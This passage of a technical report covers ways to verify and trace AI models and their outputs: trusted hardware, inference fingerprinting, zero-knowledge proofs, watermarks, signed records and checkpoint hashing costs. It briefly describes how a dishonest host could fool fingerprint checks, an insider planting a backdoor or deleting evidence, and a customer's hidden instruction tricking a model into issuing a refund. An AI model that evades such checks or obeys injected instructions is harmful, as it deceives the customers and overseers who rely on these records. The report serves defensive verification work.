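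Confidential computing no longer slows a well-configured server much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with tuned software, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software.

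Most of the avoidable loss comes from encrypting the commands that the main processor sends to the graphics processor, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In one test, the serving program sent about 185 commands per step, so encryption added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to each step and cut the speed from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Bundling the commands removes nearly all of this delay. The largest model tested, with 397 billion parameters, lost 11 per cent with inputs of about 4,000 tokens but only 2 per cent with 32,000.

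Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. Customers also have to trust the chip makers' keys and firmware. Song adds that the approach does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Running the model again

Someone who has the weights can check an answer without special hardware. Suppose the company pays a host to serve Q1 and suspects the host of using a cheaper model. The company can run Q1 on the same questions, but even an honest host may give different answers because of rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next token.

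The company can instead compare numbers from inside the model and allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host record the 128 largest values in the last layer's output once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

To save space, the host stores a curve through the 128 points instead of the points themselves. With only two points, the curve is a straight line. If the largest values are 20 at position 3 and 34 at position 10, the line y = 2x + 14 passes through both, so the host sends only the numbers 2 and 14. The company runs Q1 on the finished text and finds 20 at position 3 and 33 at position 10. The line gives 20 and 34, which is close enough. If the host had used another model, the company's largest values would probably be at other positions, where the line gives unrelated numbers.

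The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Checking is fast because the company can process a finished answer all at once instead of generating it token by token.

Ong and colleagues count how many of the 128 values differ in scale, and reject the answer if more than 38 do. Honest runs on different hardware and software never differed in more than 28. Runs with the wrong model differed in at least 125, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests. However, the researchers warn that slight fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt would be harder to detect.

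A dishonest host can still get around the check by generating the answer with a small model, then running Q1 once over the finished text. This produces a genuine fingerprint that matches even though Q1 did not generate the text.

Token-DiFR, one of the two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, checks the choice of words. A model usually picks each token with some randomness, but the random numbers come from a seed. If the company knows the seed, it can work out which token Q1 should have picked:

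| Next token | Q1's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| No | 3.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The expected token for Q1 is "No". If the host returned "Yes", the gap is 0.4. Honest hosts return the expected token more than 98 per cent of the time, so the company averages the gaps over many tokens and checks whether the average is unusually high.

In tests, Token-DiFR almost perfectly distinguished a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original within 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard version of the method missed a small increase in randomness when tested on a 30-billion-parameter model with a mixture of processor types. Because the method evaluates answers in bulk, it could not show which model wrote a single sentence, such as the one about the kettle.

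Activation-DiFR, the other method, can detect a 4-bit model from as few as two tokens. It compares compressed values from inside the model, so it has the same weakness as TOPLOC.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A company that keeps its weights secret can't let customers rerun its model, but it can attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the answer. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, produces such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

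Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

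FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas ordinary servers use floating-point numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. An honest company that serves its model in the usual way therefore often could not prove its answers under a strict matching rule. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one generated token.

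*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of an answer, including the random choices, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. The company has to serve everyone the whole-number model, which is somewhat worse at predicting text (its perplexity is 8.3 per cent higher). The proofs also leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

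Song proves randomly chosen parts of an ordinary floating-point run, which avoids the need for a whole-number model. If half the computation is false, 105 checks all miss the fraud with probability 2^−105. A provider that tries 2^64 times still has only about a 2^−41 chance of success. But the default settings guarantee nothing if less than half the computation is false. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 691 checks instead of 105. Song's main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

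Some methods check only part of a model's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) generates proofs only for randomly chosen layers and reports a single run with a 70-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the values in the network but opens only those along a path through it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to generate a full proof with an older system.

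| Method | Largest model tested | Measured overhead | Errors or limits in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | 397 billion parameters | About 1 to 3 per cent when tuned | Security not tested |
| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues) | 70 billion | 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion model | No errors |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | 30 billion | None for the host; one rerun for the checker | Missed a small change in randomness |
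| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | Ordinary answers often don't match |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the time to compute the answer | Chance of a false proof about 2^−103 |

*Beyond Training* (2026), which predates FlashProve, found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product. According to Ticong, Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

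A company could still use proofs selectively. If it serves a model that it can prove exactly, and keeps the inputs and seeds, it can generate a proof only when somebody disputes an answer. At FlashProve's measured overhead, proving one request in 1,000 would add less than 10 per cent to the GPU time.

### Labels on images and text

Images and videos are often shared outside the company that made them, so their records need to stay with them. Content Credentials, the signed labels defined by the C2PA standard, are usually stored inside the file. If the company generates a picture of how to descale a kettle, the label can state that an AI model made the picture, name the software and give the time. It also includes a digest of the picture, and the company signs the whole statement. If someone later crops the picture with compatible software, the software adds a new signed label that refers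 to the old one.

Anyone can remove the label by taking a screenshot, and many websites remove it when they compress uploads. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. The company can also store the label in a database and put an invisible watermark in the picture that links to the stored label. Someone who finds an unlabelled copy of the picture can then look up the label, but still has to judge whether the copy matches the picture that was labelled.

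Plain text is harder to label because it has nowhere to store metadata. When the customer pastes Q1's answer into an email, she copies only the words. Her email program may also replace a straight apostrophe with a curly one, and then the digest no longer matches.

A watermark can survive such changes because it is part of the wording. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model favours green ones. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens, so a count of 140 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But 14 green tokens in a 20-token answer is weak evidence, because ordinary text of that length would have at least that many about 6 per cent of the time.

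A watermark shows that a certain model probably wrote most of a text, while a signature shows exactly which text the company approved. If someone changes "60 days" to "90 days" in a long answer, the watermark remains but the signature no longer matches.

OpenAI and Adobe attach Content Credentials to images from their generators, and Google watermarks both images and text. Laws increasingly require some form of marking. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which was originally due to apply from August 2026, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. China has required labels, including hidden ones in file metadata, since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. A signed record that stays on the company's server would probably not satisfy such rules, because recipients couldn't tell from the content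 itself that a machine made it.

### When outputs become inputs

Models' answers often go back into a pipeline. In August, the company might select 50,000 of Q1's answers to train a smaller model, M3:

```
Step        Inputs                               Output
Answer      Q1 2c7e…, settings, question         answer e27d…
Select      50,000 output records, root 6f1a…    D3 b3c0…
Fine-tune   M0 3f18…, D3 b3c0…                   M3 d95e…
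```

The selection job checks the signature on each output record and confirms that the answer matches its digest. It then stores the record's hash next to the answer in D3, so the record of M3's inputs now includes the output record. If someone finds a backdoor in Q1 in October, the company can search forwards from Q1 to D3 and M3. The company can also find the false answer about the kettle and remove it before M3 learns it.

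A signature isn't enough when strangers generate the training data. *INTELLECT-2* paid people around the world to run a model and used the answers for training. Before accepting the answers, it checked them with TOPLOC, up to 100 times faster than the workers generated them. It could check just a random sample, because the workers didn't know which answers it would choose and lost money if an answer failed the check.

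Outputs also serve as evidence in evaluations. Suppose an outside laboratory tests Q1 over the internet and keeps the signed record of each answer. It can later compare the model digest in those records with the one in customers' records. If the digests differ, the company has admitted to serving customers a different model from the one the laboratory tested. Matching digests show only that the company claims to have served the same model, unless the records come with a proof or hardware evidence.

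The risk is greater when another program acts on an output. Q1 might send "refund order 5512, $40" to a payment agent. The agent should check the signature and refuse any record number it has seen before. Otherwise, someone could send the same instruction twice and get two refunds. But a valid signature doesn't make the refund legitimate, since the customer may have tricked Q1 with an instruction hidden in her message. So the payment agent needs its own limits, such as requiring a person to approve any refund over $100. Investigators can use the record to trace the refund back to the customer's message.

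### Proposed standards for output records

Sharif's proposal would standardise these links. It defines a chain of signed statements that runs from the training data through the weights and any quantised version to the running service, and then to each answer. An answer's record includes digests of the prompt, output and weights, plus a time and a sequence number. The server sends the signature in the web response's headers, or at the end if the answer is streamed.

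The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. Sharif submitted version 00 on 31 March 2026, and it expires on 2 October 2026. It is not an IETF standard, and the IETF advises citing drafts only as work in progress.

The draft also has gaps that would matter in the kettle dispute. It has no separate field for the system prompt, so a customer might not be able to tell that the company had added "always recommend our premium plan". It uses unsalted digests. The headers leave out the model version and the deployment's identifier, both of which the server signs, so the customer would need to get them elsewhere to check the signature.

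Verifying old answers is a bigger problem. The draft recommends replacing answer-signing keys at least monthly and removing each old public key from the published list after another 30 days. After that, a customer disputing an answer would need a saved copy of the key. If a key is stolen, customers must reject every answer it signed, so a company that regretted an answer could falsely report a theft to disown it. An independent timestamp from before the reported theft would help the customer show that her record was genuine.

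### One signature per answer or per batch

In Sharif's draft, the company signs every answer separately. It could instead collect the records from one second, build a Merkle tree over them and sign only the root. For a batch of 1,024 answers, it would make one signature instead of 1,024. Each customer would receive her record, the shared signature and ten digests, which add 320 bytes.

Batching saves the most space with large post-quantum signatures. In the company's archive, 1,024 ML-DSA-87 signatures take up about 4.7 megabytes, while one signature on the root takes up less than 5 kilobytes. Batching also makes records harder to remove, because deleting one answer from a signed batch changes the root.

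But a batch signature isn't ready until the batch closes. If the server crashes before then, customers may have received unsigned answers. A payment agent would also have to wait for the signature before acting on an instruction.

The company can avoid the wait by signing each answer at once with a conventional 64-byte signature, then signing an hourly root with a post-quantum algorithm and publishing it in a log. Someone who later breaks the conventional algorithm could forge a signature on a new answer but couldn't add that answer to an hour the company had already logged.

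## What does wider coverage cost?

A post-quantum signature is larger than most of the answers it covers, but negligible in size next to a 112-gigabyte checkpoint. Wider coverage adds five kinds of overhead, which grow with different quantities.

| Cost | What makes it grow | For 1,000 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hashes | Bytes | 980 terabytes to read and hash |
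| Signing | Number of signatures | 1,000 signatures, or one for the whole set |
| Storing records | Number of artefacts, and level of detail | 32 kilobytes of root hashes |
| Keeping the artefacts | Bytes, and how long the company keeps them | 980 terabytes to store |
| Running the system | Number of pipelines, keys and failed checks | Staff time |

A company can pay for some of these without the others, for example by keeping a checkpoint's hash and deleting the file.

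Google left checkpoint signing off by default because it was worried about delays, most of which come from hashing. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, hashing is expected to be the slowest part of both signing and verification, taking time proportional to the model's size on disk.

### A thousand checkpoints

At 14 bytes per parameter, as for C5, a resumable checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 980 gigabytes, compared with M1's 112. The time to hash a checkpoint is:

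time = bytes ÷ (rate of one worker × number of workers)

Hashing speed varies a lot. In a laptop test posted to Python's bug tracker, oconnor663 (2022) measured 1,816 megabytes per second for SHA-256 on a single thread, and up to 8,754 for BLAKE3, a newer hash function. *Modelstamp* (2026), which describes a tool for checking model files before they load, measured about 322 megabytes per second with SHA-256.

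| Rate of one worker | 112 GB | 980 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 322 MB/s (SHA-256, *Modelstamp*) | 5.8 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 1,816 MB/s (SHA-256, laptop) | 62 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 8,754 MB/s (BLAKE3, laptop) | 13 seconds | 1.9 minutes |

The laptop test hashed 64 kilobytes at a time, while *Modelstamp* had to read whole files of up to a gigabyte. *Modelstamp* warns that its rate may not apply to other machines, so a company should measure its own rate.

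Suppose a company trains the 70-billion-parameter model for 20 days on 64 machines with eight graphics processors each, and saves 1,000 checkpoints. Assume that each worker hashes 1,816 megabytes per second, that a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, and that training stops during hashing. If a single worker hashed every checkpoint, the pauses would total 150 hours and cost about $230,000. If one worker on each machine hashed that machine's 15-gigabyte share, each pause would last 8.4 seconds. The pauses would total 2.3 hours and cost about $3,600, or 0.5 per cent of the $737,000 run. With eight workers per machine, they would total 18 minutes.

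Even those pauses are mostly avoidable, because each machine can copy its part of the checkpoint to main memory and hash it there while training continues.

Signing takes much less time. Gan and Ghodsi measured 8.94 milliseconds for a signature, so 1,000 would take about nine seconds. With Sigstore's short-lived certificates, each signature also needs a new certificate and a log entry. Kliukovkin notes that the network overhead of such steps doesn't depend on the size of the artefact, but did not measure it.

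Storing all the checkpoints costs more than hashing them well. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. They estimate that hard drives for 1,260 petabytes would cost about €22.5 million, or roughly €18 per terabyte. At that price, drives for 980 terabytes would cost about €17,500, not including servers, electricity or a second copy.

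M1's ten checkpoints are a much smaller problem. They take up 1.12 terabytes, which is about €20 worth of hard drive space, and one worker could hash them all in ten minutes.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

Ordinary signing software reads a model into main memory and passes it through the hash function one block at a time. Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi presented in October 2025, hashes the model in the graphics processor's memory, where the model has to be loaded anyway. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. A user can therefore check a model each time it loads.

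A model's layers are usually scattered across that memory. One version of Sentry copies them into a single block before hashing, which takes as much extra memory as the model itself. Another hashes them in place and needs only 54 megabytes of extra memory for the largest model tested. This version was also the fastest in most tests.

Gan and Ghodsi compared hashing on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU and a 64-core AMD Threadripper CPU, using five models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest, GPT2-XL, is 8.6 gigabytes, and the CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function.

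| What Gan and Ghodsi timed | Largest speedup on the A6000 |
|---|---|
| Hashing a model with SHA-256 | 30 times |
| Hashing a model with SHA3 | 269 times |
| Hashing a model with a lattice hash (the family that includes LtHash) | 500 times |
| Authenticating a dataset | 180 times |
| Whole pipeline for image data | 27 times |
| Whole pipeline for text data | 10 times |

The speedup is much larger for SHA3 than for SHA-256, partly because the ordinary processor is slower at SHA3. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, so there is less time to save. At the laptop's rate, SHA-256 would take 4.7 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, so a company that already uses SHA-256 could save at most that much per load. Gan and Ghodsi wrote their own baseline for the lattice hash because Sigstore doesn't support lattice hashes.

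The SHA-256 baseline also uses only one of the Threadripper's 64 cores at a time, because ordinary SHA-256 has to finish one block before it starts the next. Sentry therefore differs from the baseline in both processor and method. A Merkle tree spread over all 64 cores might achieve much of the same gain without a graphics processor, but Gan and Ghodsi don't report that comparison.

The reported pipeline speedups include more than faster hashing. Gan and Ghodsi processed 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, each set divided among 16 simulated providers. In batches of 32, authentication took 41 per cent of CPU time for images and 76 per cent for text. Removing it entirely would have made those pipelines only 1.7 and 4.2 times as fast, so much of the reported gain must come from moving other work, such as resizing images, to the GPU.

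For a company whose pipeline already runs there, the relevant figure is Sentry's own share of the time, which was 13 per cent for images and 5 per cent for text. Going from one provider to 128 made authentication take only 15 per cent longer.

The records add proportionally more storage to datasets than to models. For ResNet152, an image model, a record with a digest for each of its 932 layers adds 0.11 per cent. Recording a digest and provider name for every item adds 6.5 per cent to the image dataset and 5 per cent to the text dataset. Each image is only 3,072 bytes, and its record is about 200 bytes. A record of that size would add 0.02 per cent to a one-megabyte photograph.

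All five models fit on a single card, but a full checkpoint of M1 would not fit in the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and a 980-gigabyte checkpoint would need many cards. Gan and Ghodsi do not report testing hashing of one model across several cards, or measuring how much hashing slows a training run on the same card. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA's processors.

Signing on the graphics processor also weakens security, because it requires copying the private key into the processor's memory. A cautious company could instead copy the digest out and sign it in a separate hardware device.

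*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes a similar design for Intel's graphics processors and for models above 100 gigabytes. It estimates that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, one after another, on an ordinary processor would take 50 to 100 hours, which is consistent with the laptop's rate.

Its claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte is harder to accept, because it would require hashing more than 1,000 gigabytes per second. If SHA3 was the function that took 26 seconds in Gan and Ghodsi's test, Sentry hashed about 90 gigabytes per second.

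### Cheaper ways to hash and sign

Sigstore's library can hash files in parallel without a graphics processor by splitting them into 1-gigabyte pieces. At the laptop's rate, 16 workers would hash M1's 16 gigabytes in 0.6 seconds instead of 8.8, but only if the drive could supply 29 gigabytes per second. Few drives can, and once hashing reaches the drive's speed, adding workers doesn't make it faster.

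Splitting the files loses no evidence, but it makes the manifest longer. BLAKE3 makes manual splitting unnecessary because it already works in parallel, but it isn't on the NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems.

Hashing a file while it is being transferred saves even more. Kliukovkin downloaded a 140-gigabyte model in 37 minutes, and hashing it during the download added no measurable time. Hashing it in a separate pass after the download added 20 minutes, or 53 per cent. For a 14-gigabyte model, the separate pass added only 7 per cent, because the computer still had the file in memory and didn't need to read it from disk.

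The same method works when a training job writes a checkpoint, and is both faster and safer. If the job wrote C5 first and then read it back to hash it, an attacker could change the file in between and get a valid digest for the altered version. But a digest computed from memory doesn't show that the drive stored the file correctly, so the company should read C5 back once and check it against the digest before deleting C4. Otherwise it might not discover that C5 is damaged until it needs to resume training, with no recent checkpoint left.

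If fine-tuning changes only some layers, the company can rehash those and reuse the old digests for the rest. Training the last 4 of M1's 32 layers would mean rehashing roughly an eighth of the model. After full fine-tuning, the company has to rehash every layer because nearly every weight has changed.

This shortcut is safe only if the other layers are unchanged. If an insider edited layer 3, the company would miss the change because it would copy that layer's old digest into the new record, so it should hash the whole model before release. A program that records which files have passed a check, so that it can skip them next time, has the same weakness. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* warns that attackers may also target the stored results.

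The company could also collect the digests of all ten checkpoints and sign them together at the end of the run. This would avoid nine certificate requests, and it is easy to arrange because Sigstore's library keeps hashing and signing separate. But until the company signs the list, anyone who can edit both the list and the checkpoint folder can replace C5 and its digest together. If the run resumes from C5, the later signature will cover the attacker's version. Batching suits artefacts that nobody will read before the batch is signed, such as a day's finished evaluation answers.

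Someone who expects audits can also record fewer states. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The system divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few updates, and saves and hashes only the values at the edges of each block. The auditor recomputes what happens inside a chosen block.

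With blocks of four layers and ten updates, the provider would save M1's weights and optimiser state 1,000 times instead of 10,000. It would save the values that pass between layers at about a quarter as many places. Larger blocks need less storage, but the auditor has to repeat more work to check each one. Jin and colleagues add that larger blocks make cheating harder to detect at the same sampling rate. The hashes take up almost no space at any block size.

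### Keeping the hash after deleting the file

Deleting the artefacts saves the most storage but loses the most evidence, because a company that keeps only a file's digest can't inspect the file later. Cankaya and colleagues assume that whoever publishes the hashes must keep all the underlying data for as long as they want to be able to show compliance.

Suppose that a year after release, the company suspects that somebody put a backdoor in C5.

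| What the company kept | Size | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Root hash | 32 bytes | Recognise C5 if somebody else has a copy |
| Root hash and weights | 16 GB | Test C5 for the backdoor and compare its weights with those of C4 and C6 |
| Whole checkpoint | 112 GB | Also examine the optimiser state and, with D2 and the code, repeat the next stretch of training |

Retraining M1 up to that point probably wouldn't reproduce C5 exactly.

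Keeping only the weights is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if the company hashed the weights and the optimiser state separately under one root. If it hashed the whole checkpoint as a single file, no signed digest would match the weights after it deleted the optimiser state.

Another compromise is to keep every tenth checkpoint, which cuts the 980 terabytes to 98. If an investigator finds a backdoor in checkpoint 510 but not in checkpoint 500, the backdoor must have appeared in between. Without the nine missing files, the investigator will find it hard to tell whether the model learned it gradually from poisoned data or somebody replaced the weights in a single step. Keeping a random selection, as SciCheck does, suits spot checks, but the file an investigation needs may be among those deleted.

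Datasets are a better use of storage. D0, D1 and D2 total about 12 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of one checkpoint, and people often discover poisoned data only after training. The company should usually keep each dataset at least as long as it runs any model trained on it, except for conversations it must delete for privacy reasons.

The company should set these periods before training starts and have a program apply them. If engineers decide case by case, an insider can delete a checkpoint that would expose them and claim they were freeing up space. The program should sign an entry for each deletion, as with deleted conversations. The company also needs a way to stop all deletions immediately when an investigation begins.

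Storing identical pieces only once can reduce the cost without deleting anything. If ten models share 28 unchanged layers, the company can keep one copy of those layers and store the rest of each model separately. However, the shared copy needs a backup, because damage to it would affect all ten models.

The company's choice of what to hash also determines how much it has to keep. Cankaya and colleagues note that a service that sends an answer one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. A 500-token answer contains about 2 kilobytes of text and 100 kilobytes of packaging. If the company hashes the network traffic, it has to keep all of it for the digest to match. Hashing only the text reduces storage by 98 per cent. The text is enough for a dispute over a refund, but an inspector looking for data hidden in the packaging would need the full traffic.

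### Staff time

For a small company, the largest cost is probably the staff time spent managing keys, handling failed checks and changing the pipeline. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, where people can sign their uploads with GPG, an older system of long-lived keys. Few do, probably because managing the keys takes continuing effort and signing slows the upload.

Checks also fail for harmless reasons, such as an expired certificate. Suppose the company runs its seven steps every week and checks four files at each step, for a total of about 1,450 checks a year. If one in 200 fails for a harmless reason and takes four hours to investigate, the company spends about 29 hours a year on false alarms, far more than it would spend waiting for hashes. If most failures are harmless, engineers may start to override them without looking, and a real attack could then get through.

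If a job continues whenever its signature check can't be completed, an attacker can bypass the check by deleting the signature. Kliukovkin's design for model serving therefore blocks the model even when the signing service is unreachable or the verifier crashes. An attacker who controls the storage can then stop the service by damaging a single file, which Kliukovkin accepts as better than serving an altered model.

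In a large training run, a failed check is expensive even if there was no attack. The 512 graphics processors in the earlier example cost about $1,500 an hour while they wait for an engineer. Someone has to be on call, with written instructions for when to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Large files also cause operational problems. In Kliukovkin's tests, the program that downloads models ran out of memory on the 140-gigabyte model, and the system kept stopping it until he quadrupled its memory limit. His design runs the signature check in the same program, so such a failure would also stop the check, although hashing didn't cause this one.

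Most of the work of changing the pipeline is done once, and there is less of it if the company builds the checks into shared tools instead of asking every team to add them. Google introduced its controls in small steps and used automated policies to reduce each team's work. Low measured overheads, such as the less than 8 per cent that Atlas added to training time, don't include this work.

Wider coverage takes staff time, but it also saves some. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that provenance records speed up the approval of new products and help engineers trace faults, for example when they need to know whether a compiler bug affected a model's answers.
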